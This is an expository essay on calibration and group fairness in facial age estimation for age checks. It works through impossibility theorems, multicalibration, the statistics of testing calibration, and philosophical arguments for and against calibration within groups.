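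*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration by the difference in outcomes between groups at the same score, which here is 23 percentage points. It also combines the differences at all scores into a weighted sum, in which differences in opposite directions cancel. If group B had no shift but a standard deviation of three years, its share of minors would be 12 points higher than group A's at an estimate of 19 and 12 points lower at 17. The weighted sum over all estimates would be zero, even though the groups differed at every estimate except 18.

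The pooling problem also occurs in face recognition, where systems convert a similarity score for two photographs into a probability of a match. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, tested a single conversion on a benchmark that covers four ethnic groups. It overstated the probability of a correct match for Asian faces and understated it for Caucasian faces. Converting scores to probabilities can go wrong in the same way in age estimation.

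### What calibration does not guarantee

A system can have equal mean absolute errors across groups without being calibrated within them. If one group's estimates are on average a year too old and another's a year too young, with the same spread, both groups have the same mean absolute error. But a person estimated to be 19 has a 50 percent probability of being under 18 in the first group and a 12 percent probability in the second. A system can also be calibrated in both groups when their errors differ. If it correctly converts estimates to probabilities for each group separately, it is calibrated in both even if the standard deviations of their errors are two and three years, which give mean absolute errors of about 1.6 and 2.4 years. On the Indian identity photographs, the mean absolute error was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, but that gap doesn't show whether a probability would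 be miscalibrated for either sex.

Equal error rates don't guarantee calibration within each group. Suppose the software works equally well on two groups, but minors make up half of one and a fifth of the other. With a challenge age of 19, the system accepts 7 percent of the 16-year-olds and refers 31 percent of the 20-year-olds in both groups. In the first group, a person estimated to be 19 has a 27 percent chance of being a minor. In the second, the chance is 8 percent, so no single probability for that estimate is calibrated in both groups.

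Calibration also does not ensure that the people a system accepts include the same share of minors in each group. Brown and Russell make this point about matches in face recognition. In the toy model, if each of these two groups has its own correct conversion and the system accepts everyone whose probability of being a minor is below 30 percent, about 10 percent of those accepted are minors in the group that is half minors, and 6 percent in the other. The shares differ even though every individual probability is right, because more of the first group's accepted members have probabilities just under 30 percent.

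A system that ignores the face can be calibrated within groups, just as it can over a whole population. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second are minors, it could give everyone in the first group a 50 percent probability of being a minor and everyone in the second 20 percent. An operator who refers anyone above 30 percent would then refer everyone in the first group, including the adults, and accept every minor in the second. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a way to discriminate while satisfying calibration, since it hurts the members of a group who differ from its average.

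Calibration therefore has to be reported with a measure of how well the system separates minors from adults. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a minor, 0 for an adult), so lower is better. In the baseline group, stating 50 percent for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25, while basing the probability on the face gives about 0.11.

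### Combinations of sex and region

A system can be calibrated for each sex and for each region but miscalibrated for every combination of the two. Suppose it assigns a 30 percent probability of being a minor to 100 people from each of four combinations. The table shows the percentage of minors in each combination, using invented figures.

| | Female | Male | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 45 | 15 | 30 |
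| East Europe | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Both regions | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The row and column averages are all 30 percent, so a developer who checked sex and then region would find nothing to correct. Yet the stated probability is 15 points off for everyone. The example adapts one from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), in which a classifier gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. It treats the sexes equally and the races equally, but no Black woman gets a positive result. Kearns and colleagues also found fairness violations in subgroups when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. Cognitec's results for East African girls suggest that such a problem is likely in age estimation.

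Checking calibration for some combinations of attributes can miss miscalibration on an attribute that the evaluator left out. Hu constructs a table of eight groups defined by race, age and sex, all with the same risk score. The outcome rate is 80 percent for each race, each age and each combination of the two, but it is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women.

Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every conceivable group. As Hu points out, for any imperfect system one can define a group containing only the people it gets wrong, and the system will be miscalibrated in that group. A workable requirement therefore has to be limited to groups that someone can identify before knowing the answers.

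Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave such a requirement the name *multicalibration*. It starts with a collection $C$ of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. For every group $S$ in $C$ and every stated probability $p$,

$$\left|\,P(\text{under 18} \mid \text{stated probability } p,\ S) - p\,\right| \le \alpha$$

The definition exempts a share $\alpha$ of each group, because some probabilities may be assigned to too few people for the average to be reliable. One person can belong to many groups in $C$, such as women, East Africans, East African women and people photographed with a webcam. The groups need not be legally protected. In the general theory, $C$ can include every sufficiently large group that a given type of simple computation can identify from the data.

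Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the effect of the extra groups with a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. Stating 50 percent for everyone is calibrated over the population, but if the data distinguish the two halves and $C$ includes them, the system must give each half its own probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a system can meet the requirement with little or no loss of accuracy.

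The protection multicalibration offers depends on which groups $C$ contains. If $C$ contains only two sexes, six regions and their twelve combinations, a system could satisfy multicalibration exactly by ignoring the face and giving each person a probability equal to the share of minors in their combination of sex and region.

### Testing calibration with people of known age

An evaluator tests calibration on people whose true ages are known. The usual method, described in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, sorts people into ten bins by stated probability and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of people in it who have the outcome. Plotting these two figures against each other for one group gives that group's calibration curve, or *reliability diagram*. The curve follows the diagonal if the system is calibrated for that group.

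Chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. In a bin of 100 people with a true probability of 27 percent, the 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{100}} = 0.087$$

or about 9 percentage points, so anything from 18 to 36 minors would be unremarkable. In the pooled example, the system states 38 percent for group A, where the truth is 27. A single bin of 100 people would miss that 11-point error about a third of the time. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 840 people.

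Checking calibration for two sexes and the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, with ten bins of 100 people in each group, takes 12,000 people of known age. They also have to be near the age threshold, because a 45-year-old whom the software never mistakes for a child adds almost nothing to the check. That total assumes the bins fill evenly. In the toy model, only about 6.5 percent of people get a probability between 20 and 30 percent, so filling that bin with 100 people takes about 1,500 from each group, or more than 18,000 in total. By comparison, NIST's sample of 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe probably includes only about 330.

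Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with models that predict illness. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulates testing a well-calibrated model 100 times, on 100 people each time, to show how much calibration curves vary by chance. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the common rule of thumb is at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, but even 200 of each can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. With twelve demographic groups, even 200 minors and 200 adults per group would require 4,800 people.

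Kearns and colleagues are less concerned about the number of groups. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ combinations, but the data needed to estimate a rate for each combination grows only in proportion to $d$. This is reassuring if error is measured as a share of the whole sample, but for a combination that makes up 2 percent of the sample, an error of one percentage point of the whole sample is 50 points within the group. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) warns that splitting people into ever more combinations loses statistical power, and this is the more relevant concern for small groups.

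Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Two sexes, six skin tones and ten bins give 120 comparisons, and about six will fall outside their 95 percent margins even if the system is perfectly calibrated. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing their permitted rate by the number of tests. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* uses it when comparing a hospital model's calibration across groups including race and gender. With 120 tests, the correction widens the margin for the bin of 100 from 9 points to about 16, so the 11-point error would usually go unnoticed.

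The usual one-number summary of each curve is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated and observed shares, but it can mislead. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain in *T-Cal* that the ordinary estimate of this error is biased upwards, so it is above zero on average even when the system is perfectly calibrated. At a stated probability of 27 percent, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3.5 percentage points in bins of 100 people and about 7 in bins of 25. A group that is rare in the test data can therefore appear worse calibrated than a common one even when the system is equally well calibrated for both.

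The number of bins also affects the calibration estimate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number grows with the sample size, and that using too many bins for a small sample leaves too few people in each. With too few bins, errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) presents a method that chooses the bins from the data, merging neighbouring bins whenever the observed share falls as the stated probability rises. This removes the evaluator's discretion over the bins but does not solve the shortage of people in small samples.

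*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure miscalibration without bins. For an age check, the method would order people from the lowest stated probability to the highest and keep a running total of the outcome minus the stated probability. The total stays near zero if the system is calibrated and drifts if the probabilities are persistently too high or too low, so the distance between its highest and lowest points, divided by the number of people, measures miscalibration. The method calculates this measure for every group, scales it by the chance variation expected in a group of that size, and reports the largest value. The scaling keeps noise in small groups from dominating the result. However, a group with 1 percent of the people then needs roughly ten times as much miscalibration as the whole population to produce the same scaled value,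 so a good score is weak evidence that the system works for a small group.

Another way to need less data is to assume that the miscalibration has a simple shape. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, describes two summary figures, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, which come from fitting a straight line between the stated log-odds and the true ones. A calibrated system has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the toy model, the one-year shift raises the intercept to 1, and a standard deviation of three years reduces the slope to 0.44. With the slope held at 1, about 100 people from a group, half of them minors, are enough to estimate the intercept to within about 0.6, and so to detect the shift. This is far fewer than ten bins require, because everyone in the group contributes to the same estimate. However, the method can miss an irregular error, such as one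 confined to a narrow range of probabilities. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting these figures with confidence intervals, ideally also for subgroups such as ethnic groups and regions.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted error in a multicalibrated system requires data from about eight times as many people if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. The factor is about four if the number of groups is fixed, as with twelve combinations of sex and region, or if the system is calibrated only over the whole population.

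A large enough sample can still have the wrong age mix. If an evaluator recruits equal numbers of 16- and 20-year-olds from a group, the baseline conversion passes the test but is wrong in a shop where only 20 percent of customers from that group are minors. The evaluator can correct for this by counting each adult in the sample four times, but needs a reliable figure for the share of minors among those customers.

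## Why calibrated probabilities and equal error rates conflict

A regulator might ask the supplier of an age check for probabilities that mean the same thing for every group and for equal error rates across groups. A system usually can't provide both, even though each sounds like equal treatment.

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, answered that people rated as high risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the gap in errors to different reoffending rates, which were 51 percent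 for black defendants in the data and 39 percent for white defendants. According to Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers studying educational and employment tests had run into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

### The theorem about average probabilities

Kleinberg and colleagues start with two groups of people, each of whom is either a minor or an adult. The system sees certain features of each person and knows what share of the people with those features are minors. That share is the same in both groups, an assumption that costs nothing because group membership can itself be a feature. The system sorts people into bins, at random if the designer wishes, and states one probability for everyone in a bin. Kleinberg and colleagues then set three conditions:

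- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- Minors receive the same average probability in both groups.
- Adults receive the same average probability in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a system can meet three conditions at once only if the groups contain the same share of minors or the features identify every minor with certainty. The conditions are that the predicted probabilities of being a minor are calibrated within each group, that minors receive the same average probability in every group, and that adults also receive the same average probability in every group.

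The proof is short. Take a group in which a share $m$ are minors, with $m$ between 0 and 1. Because of calibration, the probabilities stated in each bin add up to the number of minors in it, so the average over the whole group is $m$. Write $y$ for the average among minors and $x$ for the average among adults. Then

$$m\,y + (1-m)\,x = m, \quad\text{so}\quad (1-m)\,x = m\,(1-y)$$

The other two conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. If $y$ is less than 1, dividing gives $x/(1-y) = m/(1-m)$. The left side is the same for both groups, so both groups have the same share of minors. If $y$ equals 1, then $x$ is 0, so every minor gets a probability of 100 percent and every adult gets 0.

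The theorem doesn't depend on how the system arrives at its probabilities, so it applies to a border officer's judgement as much as to software. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the result still holds without full calibration, as long as the average stated probability differs from the share of minors by the same amount in both groups. They credit this weaker condition to work from 2024.

### The theorem about referrals

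Chouldechova looks at decisions instead of probabilities. For a group with a share $m$ of minors, let $A$ be the minor acceptance rate, $R$ the adult referral rate and $q$ the share of minors among the people referred. These are linked by

$$R = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot(1-A)$$

In a group of $N$ people, the system refers $mN(1-A)$ minors and, for each of those minors, $(1-q)/q$ adults. Dividing the number of referred adults by the $(1-m)N$ adults in the group gives the formula.

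If two groups have the same $A$ and the same $q$, their adult referral rates must be proportional to $m/(1-m)$. So when the shares of minors differ, no check can have the same $A$, $R$ and $q$ in both groups unless it refers no adults or no minors, the exceptions Matsui Smola and Smola identify. For example, a shop that asks for identification only from customers who are clearly about twelve would refer no adults, and it might miss most 17-year-olds at the same rate in both groups.

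Chouldechova calls an equal $q$ in both groups *predictive parity*. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, just as it doesn't guarantee equal shares of minors among the people accepted. Her theorem therefore doesn't by itself rule out having both calibrated probabilities and equal error rates.

### Shift, age mix and spread

The two theorems hold for any kind of prediction. Whether the conflict arises in an age check depends on why the groups differ. In the toy model, where everyone is 16 or 20, suppose the operator accepts people whose probability of being a minor is at most 10 percent. In the baseline group, these are the people with an estimated age of at least 20.2. The table compares applying the 20.2 cutoff to everyone with giving each group its own cutoff, set where that group's calibrated probability of being a minor is 10 percent.

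| Group | Minors accepted at 20.2 | Adults referred at 20.2 | Group's own cutoff | Minors accepted at own cutoff | Adults referred at own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8% | 54% | 20.2 | 1.8% | 54% |
| Estimates one year too old | 5.5% | 34% | 21.2 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 20 percent minors | 1.8% | 54% | 18.8 | 8.0% | 28% |
| Standard deviation of 3 years | 8.1% | 53% | 22.9 | 1.0% | 84% |

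Calibration and equal error rates don't conflict if a group's estimates differ from the baseline only by a shift. With a common cutoff, the group whose estimates are a year too old has three times the baseline rate of accepted minors. Calibrating that group separately amounts to subtracting the year, and both error rates then match the baseline. The group's adults lose an advantage, since the system now refers 54 percent of them instead of 34 percent. Even the algorithm with the smallest gap in Biometric Update's analysis had average shifts two years apart between its extreme groups, so this correction could matter a good deal in practice.

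The age mix does cause a conflict. At the common cutoff, the group with 20 percent minors has the same error rates as the baseline group, but applying one limit to calibrated probabilities makes the rates differ. At an estimate of 19, the probability of being a minor is 27 percent in the baseline group and 8 percent in the other, so a 10 percent limit stops people in the baseline group and lets people in the other group through.

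Chouldechova's formula shows the same effect with round numbers. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 of those checked in the first group and 300 in the second are minors. In both groups, the system refers 90 percent of the minors, and 60 percent of the people it refers are minors.

| | 100 minors in 1,000 | 300 minors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors referred | 90 | 270 |
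| All people referred | 150 | 450 |
| Adults referred | 60 of 900 | 180 of 700 |
| Adult referral rate | 6.7% | 25.7% |

An adult from the group with more minors is almost four times as likely as an adult from the other group to have to show a document. If the operator lowered that group's adult referral rate to 6.7 percent while still catching 90 percent of its minors, minors would make up 85 percent of its referrals, compared with 60 percent in the other group. A referral would be much stronger evidence of being under age in the group with more minors.

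Calibration and equal error rates can also conflict when two groups have equal shares of minors but the probabilities are more spread out in one group. Suppose each group has 50 minors and 50 adults. The software measures the first group well, and gives half its members a 10 percent probability of being a minor and the other half 90 percent. It measures the second group poorly, and gives half its members 30 percent and the other half 70 percent. All four probabilities are calibrated. In the first group, 45 minors get 90 percent and five get 10 percent, an average of 82 percent. In the second, 35 minors get 70 percent and 15 get 30 percent, an average of 58 percent. Adults average 18 percent in the first group and 42 percent in the second.

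This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because equal shares of minors make their three conditions possible to meet but don't guarantee that a given system meets them. Stating 50 percent for everyone would satisfy all three. The most accurate calibrated probabilities may not, and then any system that does must be less accurate. If the designer can't randomly assign different probabilities to people with the same features, deciding whether any system can meet the conditions and improve on a single probability for everyone is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

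The bottom row of the main table shows that, under a cautious limit, a wider spread burdens young adults. After calibration, the system accepts fewer minors in the poorly measured group than in the baseline group, but it refers 84 percent of the 20-year-olds in the poorly measured group. The software gets less information from their faces, so fewer of them fall below the 10 percent limit.

### Withholding information from the better-measured group

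*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes how to keep calibration while equalising one kind of error. The method randomly picks some members of the group that the system is more accurate for and replaces their probabilities with the group's overall share of minors. This keeps the group calibrated but makes its errors larger on average.

In the example with two scores per group, the average probability for minors falls short of 100 percent by 18 points in the well-measured group and by 42 in the poorly measured one. If everyone got 50 percent, the shortfall would be 50 points. The share of the well-measured group whose scores have to go is therefore

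$$\alpha = \frac{0.42 - 0.18}{0.50 - 0.18} = 0.75$$

Three quarters of the group would get a probability of 50 percent, whatever their faces looked like. The average probability in both groups would then be 58 percent for minors and 42 percent for adults.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution on two grounds. It achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group, and it chooses the affected people at random. They also prove that no other calibrated method can meet the same constraint with less error. In an age check, a 40-year-old with a sharp photograph could be selected at random to show a passport, and nobody in the poorly measured group would be better off.

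Equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions either. Suppose the operator accepts anyone whose estimated probability of being a minor is below 50 percent. Before the change, the system accepted 10 percent of minors and referred 10 percent of adults in the well-measured group, and both rates were 30 percent in the poorly measured group. Afterwards, it accepts 2.5 percent of minors in the well-measured group and refers 77.5 percent of adults, so both rates are further from the other group's 30 percent than before. To equalise decisions at every threshold, the operator would instead have to move a random quarter of the well-measured group's people at 10 percent into the upper bin and a random quarter of those at 90 percent into the lower one, then relabel the bins 30 and 70 percent. Both methods reduce accuracy by the same amount, raising the group's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.21.

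Sometimes even this is impossible. Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the average score of people who did not reoffend in the COMPAS data and found that doing so would require predictions worse than giving everyone in a group the same probability. The same could happen in an age check if the groups had very different shares of minors. In a group with 10 percent minors, adults' average calibrated probability of being a minor can't exceed 10 percent. In the baseline group of the toy model, where half are minors, that average is 22 percent, so withholding could not make the two equal.

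### Settling for approximate equality

A regulator would be unlikely to insist on exact equality, so it matters how much the theorems still rule out once small deviations are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version. If a system meets their conditions to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, then either the shares of minors differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or minors get an average probability of at least $1 - f(\varepsilon)$, where

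$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\ 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

For a tolerance of 1 percent, $f$ is about 0.105. This is a weak constraint, since it does not restrict two groups with 20 and 30 percent minors.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive an exact relation that is more useful. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of minors in two calibrated groups. Let $d_M$ be the amount by which the average probability for minors in group 1 exceeds that in group 2, and $d_A$ the same difference for adults. Let $e$ be the total average error in group 1, that is, the minors' average shortfall from 100 percent plus the adults' average probability. Then

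$$(m_1 - m_2)\,e = m_2\,d_M + (1-m_2)\,d_A$$

The right side is a weighted average of the two gaps. In the baseline group of the toy model, $e$ is about 0.45. The gaps average about 13 percentage points if the other group has 20 percent minors instead of 50, but only 0.9 of a point if it has 48 percent. In the 48 percent case, with the 10 percent limit, the adult referral rates would be 54 and 52 percent and the minor acceptance rates 1.8 and 2.0 percent, differences that few people would consider a conflict.

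This supports the view that the theorems sound more alarming than they are. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) derives a bound in which the tolerance is divided by the difference between the groups' base rates, so the bound is looser when the difference is small. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real-world datasets in which many models roughly satisfied all the criteria once these were slightly relaxed, and concludes that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs.

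But even a small difference in percentage points can matter in an age check. Suppose minors are 2 percent of one group's customers and 4 percent of another's. At the 10 percent limit in the toy model, the system would accept 44 percent of the minors in the first group and 31 percent in the second. The shares differ by two points, as they did at 50 and 48 percent, but now the odds of being a minor are about twice as high in the second group. This is consistent with the exact relation, which weights the gap among minors by their share, so a large gap hardly affects the total when minors are rare. A supermarket probably resembles this case more than the one with equal numbers of minors and adults.

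*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects the conflict to accuracy. It considers systems that are calibrated over the whole population but not necessarily within groups. For these systems, miscalibration between groups plus the gaps in average probability, suitably weighted, equals the Brier score multiplied by the difference between a group's share of all minors and its share of all adults. If the population stays the same, halving the Brier score halves this total. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another. In experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one form tended to increase another, and the total grew as accuracy fell.

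However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in this total, as they do in the weighted sum of miscalibration, so the total can miss a conflict caused by spread. In the example with two scores per group, minors in the well-measured group score 24 points higher on average than minors in the poorly measured group, and adults score 24 points lower. The sum is zero, as it must be when both groups have the same share of minors, so a regulator who relied on it would not see that the system serves one group worse.

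### Calibrated probabilities with equal decisions

Calibration and equal error rates can also be required of different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration for the probabilities and equal error rates for the decisions an operator makes by comparing those probabilities with a single threshold. The general impossibility result doesn't apply here because it concerns a single output that has to satisfy both requirements.

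In the toy model, a system could be calibrated and still have equal error rates in the baseline group and the group with 20 percent minors. It would give only two probabilities of being a minor in each group, one for people with an estimated age below 20.2 and one for everyone else. These calibrated probabilities would be 65 and 4 percent in the baseline group, and 31 and 1 percent in the other. A limit of 10 percent would then divide both groups at 20.2, so their error rates would be equal.

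The system again withholds information from the operator. In the group with few minors, a person with an estimated age of 20 has a 3 percent chance of being under age, but the operator sees 31 percent, the average for everyone in that group whose estimate is below the cutoff. An operator who saw the 3 percent would accept the person. So calibrated probabilities and equal error rates can coexist, but in this case only if the probabilities are less informative than the software could make them.

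### Comparing people of the same age

The theorems divide people into minors and adults, which puts a 14-year-old in the same class as a 17-year-old. A group can then have a higher acceptance rate just because its minors are older, as in NIST's comparison of girls and boys. On the Cognitec figures, with a challenge age of 25, the rate is 1.4 percent for minors spread evenly over ages 14 to 17. It is 2.1 percent if 60 percent of the minors are 17, 20 percent are 16 and the rest are split between 14 and 15. Comparing people of the same age avoids this problem.

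Estimating age directly might also avoid the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* extends the analysis to outcomes with more than two values, such as age. Calibration then means that people estimated to be 22 are 22 on average in both groups, and balance means that people who are truly 17 get the same average estimate in both. A system can satisfy both conditions without being perfect, even if one group is older on average.

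The paper's example, translated into ages, has people spread evenly between 10 and 26. The software can detect only whether someone is over 18, so it estimates 14 for everyone under 18 and 22 for everyone over. One group makes up 10 percent of the people under 18 and 90 percent of those over. Within each half, the two groups have the same distribution of ages, so the estimates are calibrated for both, and everyone of a given age gets the same estimate. Individual estimates can be wrong by up to four years. But the software never mistakes a child for an adult, so these errors would matter little at a legal age of 18.

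The paper also shows that the impossibility returns if a group's share of the people at each age only rises or only falls with age, and if the average estimate goes up by no more than a year for every year of true age. A system can then be both calibrated and balanced only if its estimates are perfect or the groups have the same age mix. Age estimators probably come close to meeting the condition on average estimates, since NIST's results show their estimates leaning towards middle age. The condition on the groups would hold wherever one group is consistently younger than the other, which is also where an age mix problem is most likely.

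The toy model has only two ages, so matching people by age is the same as comparing minors with minors and adults with adults. Matching removes a misleading comparison, but a calibrated system still accepts 1.8 percent of 16-year-olds in the baseline group and 8.0 percent in the group with few minors.

### People near the threshold

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against equalizing error rates. It recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and applying the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups because they depend on how many people in each group have risks near the threshold. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

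Cognitec's adult referral rate at a challenge age of 25 is about 14 percent if ages are spread evenly from 18 to 71, but 92 percent if the adults are 18, 19 and 20 in equal numbers. A community of students would therefore have a much higher adult referral rate than one of pensioners, even if the software were equally good at estimating both groups' ages. Equalizing the rates would mean sending pensioners for document checks or letting through students whom the software can't tell from 17-year-olds.

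Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments often treat low-risk people in one group as high-risk and high-risk people in another as low-risk, and may harm both groups. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports an example from one synthetic dataset, where a constraint meant to equalise the false discovery rate raised it for both groups. In an age check, that rate would be the share of adults among the people referred. The example shows only that this outcome is possible.

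The argument is convincing when the gap comes from the groups' different age mixes. If minors are rarer in one group, an estimate of 19 is weaker evidence that someone from that group is under age, and weighing the evidence correctly leads to different error rates.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is less convincing when groups differ in the spread of their age estimates. They define a person's risk as the probability of being a minor given the information available to the system. The 20-year-olds in the group with a three-year standard deviation are the same age as those in the baseline group, and the two groups have equal shares of minors. More of them are above the limit only because the software estimates their ages less precisely, so calling them riskier would penalize them for the software's weakness.

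Corbett-Davies and Goel regard calibration as a weak guarantee because a designer can satisfy it while leaving out useful information. They mention commercial programs that struggled to classify the gender of dark-skinned people, perhaps because common facial datasets contain few of them. Pleiss and colleagues, who take error rates more seriously, recommend more data or better features for the group with the larger errors. In the toy model, reducing that group's standard deviation from three years to two would cut its adult referral rate from 84 to 54 percent. At the same 10 percent limit, its minor acceptance rate would rise from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

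## Whether fairness calls for calibration within groups

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated probabilities can conflict with equal error rates, and a regulator who can't have both needs a reason to prefer one. Most philosophical writing on this choice concerns tools that predict reoffending. It also applies to age checks, except that the person in front of the camera already is or isn't 18, whereas nobody yet knows whether a defendant will reoffend. A probability in an age check therefore expresses only the operator's ignorance.

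### Two proposals under one name

"Calibrate by group" covers two separate changes to Bayes' rule. For a group $g$, the operator replaces the general scatter $s(x \mid a)$ with the group's scatter $s_g(x \mid a)$, and the general age mix $m(a)$ with the group's age mix $m_g(a)$.

Using the group's own scatter $s_g$ corrects for the software's errors on that group, such as making them look a year too old or scattering their estimated ages more widely. Using the group's own age mix $m_g$ takes into account the ages of the other group members who come to be checked, which is not a fact about the software.

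How well the software works on each group is a separate matter from the group's mix of ages. If the software worked equally well on every face, it would need no correction by group, but the age mixes would differ as much as before.

Calibration within groups generally requires an operator to correct the age estimator for each group and to use each group's own age mix. An operator could instead make only the first change and use one age mix for everybody. The probabilities would then be wrong within any group whose age mix differed from the shared one, so this approach would not be calibrated within groups, though it may still be fairer than making both changes.

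### A number that means the same for everyone

The argument for calibration has four premises:

1. The operator applies one limit to everybody's stated probability, for example 10 percent.
2. If a stated 10 percent corresponds to different shares of minors in different groups, the operator is in effect applying a different limit to each group.
3. The limit expresses how bad it is to let a minor through compared with referring an adult.
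4. It is unfair to give the same harm less weight because of the group that the person harmed belongs to.

An operator who treats everyone with the same score alike can therefore still treat people unequally. Long (2021) points out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that miscalibration works like a hidden threshold that differs between groups.

In the toy model, everyone is 16 or 20. If the software makes a group look a year too old and nobody corrects for this, a limit of 10 percent lets in people from that group whose true probability of being 16 is up to 23 percent. A 10 percent limit treats accepting a minor as being as bad as referring nine adults, whereas a 23 percent limit treats it as being only as bad as referring 3.3. The check therefore treats children in this group as if they mattered about a third as much, although nobody decided that they should.

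Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches calibration by elimination. Each person in an imaginary population gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The obvious way to predict whose coins will land heads is to read each label, state that chance, and predict heads if it is above 50 percent. No other method could do better, and it is hard to see how this one could be unfair to anybody because of their room.

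Suppose that room A happens to contain 12 people with 75 percent coins and 8 with 12.5 percent coins, and room B contains 10 with 60 percent coins and 10 with 40 percent coins. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, each room has ten heads and ten tails. Yet the method wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten people whose coins land tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for one of the ten people whose coins land heads in room A and four of the ten in room B.

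Hedden tests a prediction method against eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and it violates all of them except calibration within groups. If the method is perfectly fair, fairness can't require the ten criteria it violates.

This rules out the rival criteria but doesn't show that fairness requires calibration, and Hedden's positive case for it is short. He argues that without calibration, the same score is different evidence for people in different groups, which "seems to amount to" treating them differently because of their group. He adds that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that fairness may require only the weaker version, in which the shares are equal across groups.

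### Objections to the coins, and to calibration itself

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

Each of Hedden's coins is labelled with its own chance of landing heads, but faces have no such label. The software has to infer what a face suggests about age from other people's faces, so a person can be worse off because the developer collected few pictures of people like them. No one could predict the people in room B any better, because their coins are nearly even, whereas a group of 17-year-olds may be hard to assess because of choices someone made about training data.

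Hedden concedes that his coin example is unrealistic, and that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression. But the example is a fair method with unequal error rates, and one such method is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal rates. It doesn't show that a system is fair if its error rates are unequal because it measures one group badly.

Other critics question whether fairness requires calibration at all. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in standard non-algorithmic contexts such as hiring, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should differ. The comparison is somewhat persuasive. A good degree may predict good work slightly better for men than for women, and few people would accuse an employer who reads all degrees alike of bias. But unlike a degree, a system that gives probabilities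 attaches a specific figure to a person, such as a 27 percent chance, and an operator who acts on that figure relies on its being correct.

In a footnote, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes miscalibration due to different base rates from miscalibration with other causes, and excludes the latter from its argument. In an age check, different base rates mean that the groups have different age mixes. The paper's objection therefore does not undermine the case for correcting shift and spread.

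Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that calibration concerns what people should believe, whereas questions of fairness usually concern what they do. In one of her examples, a mother finds a live bat in the house where her baby lives. The doctor thinks it extremely unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies kills. Hellman also imagines an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. She argues that whether this is unfair to the men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades, since undeserved high grades may well trouble us less than undeserved low ones.

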